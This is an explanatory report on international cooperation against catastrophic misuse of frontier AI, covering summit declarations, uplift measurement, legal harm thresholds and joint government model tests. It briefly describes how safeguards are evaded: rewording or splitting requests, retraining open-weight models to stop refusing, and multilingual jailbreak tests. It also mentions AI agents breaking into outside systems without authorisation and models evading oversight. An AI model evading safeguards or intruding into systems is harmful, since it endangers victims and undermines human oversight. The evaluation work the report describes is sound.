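# International cooperation on catastrophic misuse of frontier AI in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation

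## What is catastrophic misuse of frontier AI, and why do states cooperate on it?

Catastrophic misuse of frontier AI is the deliberate use of the most capable AI models to cause harm on a very large scale. Governments have treated it as a shared problem since November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government. The declaration lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern, and in it the governments agreed to work together to identify the risks of advanced AI and build up evidence about them. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding.

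### The basic terms

General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, from writing text to programming. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of their day. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer does, though it can still help with the same harms. Lawmakers who want a fixed threshold use computing power instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether that threshold still identifies frontier models.

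Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second in a series of scientific assessments that the Bletchley summit started, uses "loss of control" only for the extreme case in which nobody has a clear way to regain control. The victim of an attack may be unable to tell misuse from loss of control, so the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems without authorisation, tested some of the same channels between governments that misuse would.

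Safeguards are measures to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and limit who has access. They combine these measures because none is fully reliable. According to Bengio and colleagues, users can still sometimes get harmful output by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

Most of these measures work only while the developer controls access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, so anyone can run it on their own machine. A user with some skill can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and no company sees how it is used after that. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap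 holds for dangerous capabilities too, safeguards on a closed model delay unrestricted access to those capabilities by months rather than years.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with an AI system than with the other tools available. The comparison is the point of the measure, since a model that recites a textbook adds little for somebody who owns the textbook. Researchers estimate it with an uplift study: one group of people attempts a task with the model, another attempts it with, say, the internet alone. If p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it, there are two ways to state the result:

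- as a difference, p₁ − p₀
- as a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀

In a hypothetical example, 1 in 1,000 people who attempt a hard laboratory procedure succeeds with ordinary tools, and 5 in 1,000 succeed with a model's help. The model multiplies the success rate by 5 but raises it by only 0.4 percentage points, or four extra successes per 1,000 attempts. At an easier task, 400 in 1,000 succeed unaided and 600 in 1,000 succeed with the model. The success rate is multiplied by only 1.5 but rises by 20 percentage points, or 200 extra successes per 1,000 attempts. The fivefold increase sounds more alarming, even though it adds one-fiftieth as many successes.

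A small difference between p₁ and p₀ can still matter a great deal. The expected number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by p₁ − p₀, so ten attempts at the hard procedure yield 0.04 expected extra successes. If a single success would kill 10,000 people, that is 400 extra expected deaths. Biological weapons roughly fit this pattern, since attempts are few but the worst case is very bad, while cybercrime involves many attempts that mostly do limited damage.

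Low success rates are also hard to measure. With the rates above and 100 people in each group, there is about a 55 per cent chance that nobody in either group succeeds, in which case the study gives no estimate of the ratio. Developers therefore often have to decide under uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

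The choice of baseline can determine the result of a risk assessment. Many assessments measure marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If assessors compare each new model with the previous one, every release can look harmless. Yet five releases that each add a tenth of a percentage point would raise the success rate in the invented example from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, a sixfold increase. California's statute avoids this problem, at least for information that a model reveals. It exempts such information only when a substantially similar version is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot claim the exemption by showing that an earlier AI model already provided it.

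### When is a harm catastrophic?

There is no agreed threshold for catastrophic harm. The Bletchley text refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but gives no figure and lets countries classify risks according to their own circumstances. Legislators and companies have had to set their own thresholds. An earlier draft of California's law set the threshold at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the enacted version lowered it to more than 50. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier developers, began at 100 or more, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that New York then amended the act to use California's term and figures.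 The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for deciding which capabilities need extra protection, sets a far higher threshold.

| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| "Critical harm", New York, December 2025 version | 100 or more | $1 billion |
| "Catastrophic risk", California, and New York since its amendment | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
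| "Severe harm", OpenAI | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |

OpenAI's threshold is at least twenty times California's for casualties and at least a hundred times California's for financial damage. An AI-assisted pathogen release that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under the California statute but not as "severe harm" under OpenAI's policy, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

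Definitions of catastrophe depend on the kind of event as well as its size. California's definition covers only damage from a single incident, and only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or certain serious crimes "with no meaningful human oversight". On a plain reading, it excludes a billion-dollar cyberattack in which a gang directs a model step by step, even though this is a straightforward case of misuse. It also omits disinformation. Even if legislators added disinformation to the list, the definition would miss most of the damage, which seldom comes from a single incident with a countable number of deaths. Two governments that report on "catastrophic" risk may therefore be counting different things.

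### Why one state cannot manage the risk alone

A company may build a model in one country, attackers may use it from another, and the victims may live in a third. The developer's home state can regulate the company, and the state where the attackers live can arrest them, but the victims' state can do neither without help. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, based her case for the Bletchley summit on this point, saying in the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) that "no single country" could face the risks alone.

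Few states have any frontier AI developer to regulate. According to *AI explained*, Dickinson's UN News summary of a UN scientific panel's first findings, the United States holds about three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Companies in those two countries also build most of the advanced models. For closed models, the two governments could in principle oversee nearly all the firms concerned. But the other Bletchley countries still have a role, because evidence of misuse appears wherever the victims are, such as in a hospital's network logs or a cluster of unusual infections, and neither government can collect it everywhere.

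Open-weight models increase this dependence because once one country allows a release, no government can recall the weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a saved copy. States disagree about how to respond. Bengio and colleagues note that open weights let poorly funded researchers adapt a model to a minority language and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. In his foreword to the same assessment, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, lists "responsible openness" and fair access to computing power among the Global South's needs. A rule against publishing weights would protect every country from some attacks but would burden poorer countries more than rich ones.

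Evidence about misuse is also divided between companies and governments. Companies conduct many of the safety assessments of their own products and have commercial reasons to keep the results private. Only the provider of a closed model can see what its users ask for. Governments hold classified intelligence about hostile groups, which developers lack. For example, a company may know that an unidentified user has tried to get a model to design malicious code, while an intelligence service in another country knows who the person is but has never seen the requests.

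Sharing detailed warnings about what a model can do is risky because the warnings also describe what a misuser could try. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, so some of the cooperating governments may themselves be misusing it.

### The kinds of instrument

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. It can ban an activity, require its parties to declare what they hold, and give inspectors a right of entry, but only if the parties agree to those terms. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, for example, bans biological weapons but has no inspection body. A treaty generally binds companies only through the laws that each party passes at home. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an AI arms control treaty between the two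 leading AI powers, the United States and China, "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Governments have mostly used non-binding declarations instead. A state endorses the text politically and faces no legal consequence if it then does nothing. This is why rivals that would never ratify a common treaty will still endorse a declaration together. A declaration can also start work that continues after the meeting, as Bletchley did with the International AI Safety Report.

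AI institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, do some of the work. The UK announced the first in October 2023. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links several of them, and its members can agree on methods and run the same tests side by side. The Network cannot order a developer to hand over a model, so each institute relies on its own country's law or the company's consent to get access.

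A scientific panel reviews the research so that governments can argue from the same facts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which makes no policy recommendations. The UN has its own panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Dickinson describes the UN panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, and neither body can impose rules.

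A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the chance that rival states misread each other. If an AI-driven intrusion hits a power grid in one country and appears to come from another, the suspected government can use a direct line to say quickly that it ordered no attack. However, that government may lie or not answer. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, and the investor Stephen Wu told reporters that the main questions were whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the channel without saying whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

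Direct duties on developers come from domestic law. California can fine a company that conceals a serious incident, but only if the company falls under its jurisdiction.

### Timeline

- November 2023: 28 countries and the EU endorse the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joins them in October 2024.
- May 2024: Governments hold a second summit, in Seoul.
- January and February 2025: The first International AI Safety Report appears, and Paris hosts the third summit.
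- 2025: The UN General Assembly sets up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence.
- December 2025: The International Network of AI Safety Institutes drops "safety" from its name and becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report comes out on 3 February, the date in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. India hosts the AI Impact Summit the same month.
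- July 2026: The UN schedules the start of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance for 6 July in Geneva, with the panel's preliminary report as groundwork.
- September 2026: The United States and China agree on an incident channel and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports.
- November 2026: Donald Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promises more cooperation on AI, but there is no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.
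- December 2026: The G20 summit takes place in Miami, the next expected meeting of the two presidents according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

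## How do international agreements describe the three risks?

Of the declarations from the four AI summits held between November 2023 and February 2026, only the Bletchley Declaration mentions cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation together. Ministers at Seoul wrote about biological and chemical weapons. Of the three risks, the Paris statement mentions only disinformation, and the New Delhi declaration mentions none. In 2026 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, took up AI-enabled cyberattacks outside the summit series.

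### The wording of the Bletchley Declaration

In the declaration's central passage, the governments distinguish two sources of harm, "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They write that they are "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". "Such risks" refers to both sources, so the sentence covers loss of control as well as misuse.

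The governments are also concerned about cases "where frontier AI systems may amplify risks such as disinformation". Disinformation is an existing harm that AI could enlarge, while cybersecurity and biotechnology are fields in which a model might give someone a dangerous ability. The two kinds of risk therefore need different evidence. A laboratory can test whether a model finds software flaws or corrects a mistake in a virology protocol. Testing the model alone cannot show amplification, because researchers have to compare what audiences see and believe with what they would have seen and believed without it.

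An earlier paragraph of the declaration, on the risks of AI in daily life, also mentions the capability to "generate deceptive content", near its references to fairness, bias and privacy. The governments treated deception as both an everyday problem and a frontier one. The UK government's press release left out these distinctions and referred to "cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation risks". ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* likewise described three key areas of risk. The simple list of three that people now associate with Bletchley is closer to the press release than to the declaration.

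The declaration also defines the frontier more broadly than most later texts. It covers general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". This matters most in biology, where a model that can only design proteins might still be dangerous.

The governments set themselves an agenda in two parts:

- They would identify risks of shared concern and build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them, and keep it up to date as capabilities grow.
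- They would build "respective risk-based policies", which could differ with national circumstances and law. These would include more transparency from developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and expertise inside government.

The governments agreed to develop shared evidence but keep separate laws, which let China, the United States and the EU endorse one text without agreeing on how to regulate AI. To support the shared evidence, the governments promised to back an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".

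The version that the UK government published leaves much undefined. The governments did not say whether they meant misuse by individuals, gangs or states. They wrote "biotechnology", which covers vaccine laboratories as well as weapons programmes, and did not mention weapons. They did not say how to decide when a national worry becomes a "risk of shared concern", or who should decide. They only encouraged developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency", and they included no procedure for passing sensitive findings from one government to another. Because the core promise is to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", a state could claim to have kept it by studying the risks without acting on them.

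Some of these gaps drew immediate comment. Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, told ITPro that open-source developers were close behind the big companies and would not follow the guidelines. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told it that the test would be cooperation on concrete steps. He hoped that governments at the next summit, in South Korea, would decide which standards had to be international and which they could leave to each country.

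### Seoul and the attempt to set thresholds

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three documents that governments agreed to in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration and its annex, a statement of intent on safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement the next day.

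The leaders' declaration names none of the three domains. It calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and notes the safety commitments that AI companies made at the same summit. Its annex is more practical and lists steps that the leaders "may" take together, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations and data sets. The leaders also said they aimed to create "an international network among key partners", the origin of today's Network of AI institutes. No other summit text has such a detailed plan for gathering and sharing evidence, but the steps are optional, and neither China nor India was among the eleven endorsers.

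The ministers described the risk more precisely than the Bletchley governments had. They wrote that a model could pose "severe risks" if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This kind of assistance is known as uplift, but the ministers did not say how much of it is meaningful. They also tied the risk to existing law, citing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep such weapons from non-state actors. Their description does not cover a government that uses AI in its own secret weapons programme, although the treaties do.

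The other severe risk they described was a model that evades human oversight, which is a loss-of-control risk. They did not include cyberattacks or disinformation.

The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". Under this wording, an assessor considers what a model could do without its safeguards. A model might exceed the threshold and still be fit for release if its safeguards worked. The approach suits open-weight models because it measures the capability available to someone determined to misuse them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the thresholds as the main result of the meeting.

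The ministers hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready before the next summit, in France. That was an unusually firm deadline for this kind of text, but the Paris summit's statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds.

China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the ministerial list, while Mexico appears for the first time. China's absence is much weaker evidence that it objected to the sharper language on weapons than a public refusal would be.

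### Paris and New Delhi

Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and Australia, signed the joint statement at the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025). Its themes were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety. Disinformation was the only one of the three Bletchley domains that the statement still covered, in a promise to continue addressing AI's risks to "information integrity".

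The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement. A British government spokesperson said the UK agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address harder questions about national security. The US government did not publish a comparable list of objections, but Vice President JD Vance raised a different concern at the summit, that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry.

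A year later, both countries endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration, which has even less about security. In its one passage on the subject, the participants note "that deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognise "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and appropriate policy frameworks (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety", "risk" or "misuse". Its main practical contribution to evidence is the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform where countries can find shared tools, benchmarks and best practices.

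Britain's 2025 objection applies at least as strongly to the New Delhi statement, so it cannot fully explain why Britain refused the earlier statement and accepted this one. The change in the American position is easier to understand, because the New Delhi participants promised to respect national sovereignty and praised voluntary measures by industry, which is close to what Vance had asked for.

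Governments settled the security passage before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, contains the same wording. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the final declaration came out a day later than expected, backed by 88 countries and organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The ministry's list now has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes Russia, Iran and all the original Bletchley countries except Nigeria and Türkiye.

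### The G7 and UN texts

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct developed through their Hiroshima AI Process. These are instructions to companies and other AI developers rather than promises by states. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* states that developers should not release systems that "facilitate terrorism, enable criminal misuse, or pose substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. Developers should also watch for patterns of misuse after release and share information on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to get around safeguards. To address deceptive content, the principles recommend watermarks and other marks of origin "where technically feasible".

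The code of conduct is more specific. It warns of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including that AI could make it easier for non-state actors to develop weapons, as Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* reported. It also lists offensive cyber capabilities and AI's potential to facilitate disinformation. The G7 had therefore covered all three risks in writing before the Bletchley summit, though only seven countries and the EU were involved, and the document was addressed to developers.

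The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also known as resolution 79/325, sets the terms for the UN's scientific panel and for the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Dialogue lasts up to two days and ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, so governments do not have to negotiate a common text.

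The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025 does not list dangers. The Dialogue's topics include "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software, and its stated purpose is to support the Sustainable Development Goals and close digital divides. Member states also limited the Dialogue and the panel to the "non-military domain". A criminal gang's attack on a hospital network is plainly within that mandate, but if a military unit carried out the same attack, some governments could argue that the panel should not examine it. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which shows that no state insisted on a recorded vote but not that every state actively endorsed the text.

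At the first Dialogue, in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to IISD (2026). The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must produce a summary and also consult governments on "common understandings" about priority areas. Those consultations are the UN's next formal opportunity to develop a shared description of misuse.

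G7 digital ministers who met in Paris on 29 May 2026 stressed the need to stay ahead of cyberattacks and of "the development of chemical and biological capabilities", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. They also agreed to keep discussing how their frameworks for assessing AI risk fit together.

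At Evian in June, the G7 leaders asked their cyber expert group to "enhance information sharing" because of recent developments in frontier models, and encouraged more contact between cybersecurity agencies (*Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*, 2026). Both points appear in a statement about economic growth, and the leaders' immediate worry was the financial system. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* linked the discussion to Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws and that experts feared attackers could use. The leaders also agreed on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026).

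The digital ministers met again online on 20 October. They discussed how to share information and respond quickly when advanced AI is involved in a cyberattack, and agreed to consider common methods of assessing risk, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. The meeting produced a chair's statement on AI security, and a specialist high-level group is one option for further work, according to 春夏冬's (2026) *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

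### The texts compared

| Text | Who endorsed, who did not | Domains named | Word for severity | Commitment on evidence | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima principles and code, October 2023 | G7 members | All three, in the code | "substantial risks" | Developers should share test reports and incidents | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China; New Zealand later | All three | "serious, even catastrophic" | Build a shared scientific understanding; support a research network | No |
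| Seoul Declaration and annex, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | None | Possible steps: share model information, monitor incidents, build tests together | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; China, Brazil and Ireland absent | Biological weapons, with chemical | "severe" | Develop thresholds before the next summit; share test data sets | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries; the US and UK declined | Disinformation, as "information integrity" | None | None on misuse | No |
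| UN resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Adopted without a vote | None | None | Annual report by 40 experts | Creates two UN bodies; no duties on states' AI policy |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency, with the US, UK, China and Russia | None | None | Shared library of tools and benchmarks | No |
| G7 Evian statement, June 2026 | G7 members; Egypt, Kenya and South Korea in support | Cybersecurity | "potential risks" | Cyber expert group to share more information | No |

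The texts with the widest support are the least specific. The UN resolution and the New Delhi declaration name no domain, while the most detailed promises on evidence came from the eleven endorsers of the Seoul annex. Some of this is to be expected, since each additional government can object to a phrase. But the number of governments alone does not explain it, because the United States, China, India and Brazil all accepted the word "catastrophic" and a list of domains at Bletchley.

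### Did the summits move away from safety?

People who follow the summits often say that governments lost interest in safety after Bletchley. The names of the meetings fit this account, changing from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The wording of the agreements fits it too. "Severe" replaced "catastrophic" at Seoul, and the texts agreed in Paris and New Delhi contain no word for extreme harm.

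The account is accurate for the summit declarations from 2025 onwards but leaves out what happened before and outside them. At Seoul, ministers dropped cyberattacks and disinformation but went much further on biological weapons than governments had at Bletchley. They specified who might misuse AI and for which type of weapon, and they planned to set thresholds by a fixed date. The main change came at Paris, where the planned thresholds were not presented.

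The change of government in Washington in January 2025 cannot fully explain why the Paris statement was thin, because the Trump administration did not sign it. The summit hosts also had their own priorities. France wanted its summit to cover investment and public benefit as well as risk, and India put access and development first. At the New Delhi summit, Indian and American aims were similar, and the published texts do not show which mattered more.

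Other forums also took up misuse. The G7 meetings of May, June and October 2026 all dealt with AI and cyberattacks, and the ministers who met in May also raised biological and chemical capabilities. In November, Canada published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which brought safety back into the title of an international text. The declaration opens with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

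Bitter points out that the G7's framework excludes China, which endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts. The Evian statement also does not address disinformation. By late 2026, governments were acting more on their shared concern about misuse, but fewer of them were involved and they focused mostly on cyberattacks.

### The dispute over the catastrophic framing

Critics of the Bletchley approach argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. Rashik Parmar, then head of BCS, the British professional body for computing, told ITPro that personalised fake news at the next election was "more pressing than speculation about existential risk". He still welcomed the declaration because it mentioned disinformation. The critics' argument has force because officials and researchers have limited time, and work on a hypothetical pandemic leaves less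 of it for problems such as biased hiring software.

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, defended the framing. He considered it an important step that governments agreed that future systems could cause catastrophic harm "if safety is not made a priority". The declaration's text also addresses part of the criticism. The governments listed human rights, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy before turning to frontier AI, and called all of these issues "critically important".

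The New Delhi declaration drops the catastrophic language of earlier summit texts, and it no longer mentions bias, privacy, human rights or disinformation either. If catastrophic language had been crowding these present harms out of the texts, they should have reappeared once governments dropped it. This is only a rough test because it relies on one declaration, and crowding out could still happen in budgets and research programmes.

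The line between present and catastrophic harm has also become less clear. Jiji Press reported in October 2026 that AI misuse was a suspected factor in a sharp rise in break-ins to Japanese companies' computer systems. Work on extreme cyberattacks overlaps heavily with work on everyday ones, since a hospital needs much the same defences against both. The objection is stronger for biological weapons, where governments must spend money on an event that may never occur.

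Developing countries have raised a different concern. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiations for the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg in an interview that some governments pushed back against the language of AI safety because they suspected it was "a way to prevent access". They feared a repeat of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five recognised powers keep weapons that the other parties give up. China made a related point at Bletchley, where its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, said in a speech quoted by BusinessCloud that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI".

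The usual reply is that protection and access do not conflict. A country with few security specialists has more to lose from AI-enabled attacks than a rich one, and gains from shared warnings it could not produce itself. The Bletchley governments tried to offer both, through support for "development-orientated approaches" and help in building capacity. Dwan also sees growing agreement among governments that they need to discuss safety and risk management.

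The sceptics nevertheless gained a good example in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice, according to Bitter. The Straits Times described the order as a demand to block foreign nationals' access. The order cut off even close American allies, which had no say in it. At Evian, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. To governments that expect to be excluded, this scheme looks much like the two-tier system they feared.

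## What have governments' joint tests of AI models found?

Government AI institutes tested models together three times, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They found that different institutes could get quite different scores from the same model, that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and that models carrying out tasks did worse on safety than models answering questions. The exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so the results are weak evidence of how dangerous any particular model is. They covered only one of the three Bletchley domains, cybersecurity.

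### The Network and its change of name

The Network, which leaders had proposed at Seoul, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as chair. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, listed four priorities in a fact sheet for the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: research on AI safety, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. Members also announced more than $11 million for research. The money was for safeguards against non-consensual deepfakes and fraud, according to *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) by the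 Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group.

Members dropped "safety" from the Network's name when they met in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the new name to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress", but neither reason explains why members removed the word "safety".

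Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the renaming as part of a series, after the United States and the United Kingdom removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. A few weeks before the San Diego meeting, Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) had criticised Britain for moving away from AI safety to align with new American priorities. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* more neutrally described a move from "institutional safety frameworks" towards comparable scientific methods.

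The series continued in 2026, when NIST's AI Safety Consortium became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. According to The National (2026), NIST said that the group would focus on innovation and adoption and that the change would help it carry out President Trump's AI action plan. That reason is more openly political than any the Network has given, though the consortium is an American body.

The renaming changed the Network's stated purpose more than its testing. The institutes had already said in November 2024, when "safety" was still in the name, that their first exercise was about methods and would not produce new safety results. But the Network now presents evaluation mainly as a way to help businesses and governments use AI with confidence.

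### The three exercises at a glance

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead institutes | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cyber) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (cyber) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B; only Mistral Large for cyber | Two models as agents and two others for cyber, names withheld |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
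| Test items | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language; 40 cyber tasks and 13,000 cyber prompts | 156 tasks per language; 119 cyber tasks |
| Scoring | Automatic | Human annotators and a model acting as judge | Human annotators and two judge models; for cyber, whether the agent solved the task |

### November 2024: one model, three sets of scores

The institutes chose an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The benchmarks covered primary-school maths, reading comprehension, and knowledge in fourteen languages, and none concerned misuse. The institutes knew that models had probably become too good at the first two for the scores to be very informative, but they wanted to see whether three teams would get the same results.

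When teams from Singapore, the UK and the US tested the same model on maths problems, their scores at first differed. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports initial scores of 89.9 per cent for Singapore, 94.8 for the UK and 96.4 for the US. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They exchanged code and output logs and traced the gap to their test software, which extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

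Debugging could not remove a difference between the teams on the reading-comprehension benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions can't be answered from the passage, which tests whether the model makes something up. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time improving its prompts, while the other two teams gave basic instructions.

| Institute | Score out of 100 |
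|---|---|
| US | 82.7 |
| Singapore | 77.5 |
| UK | 73.3 |

All three scores are correct. The American one is closer to the best the model can do, and the British one is closer to what it does with little help. The difference would matter if governments adopted the kind of threshold that ministers proposed at Seoul. If the threshold on this test were 80, the model would be above it by the American score and below it by the other two.

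The US institute ran the fourteen-language benchmark alone. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute wrote its worked examples in English for every language, which may have contributed to the gap.

### February 2025: do safeguards work in other languages?

A safeguard that works only in English leaves an obvious gap, since a user can translate a request. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how nine members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts:

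- 251 attempts to get around safeguards, known as jailbreaks
- 148 prompts on privacy
- 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property

For some languages, the institutes translated only part of the set. A third model graded the answers, and speakers of each language then graded them again. Where the two grades differed, the institutes used the human one.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

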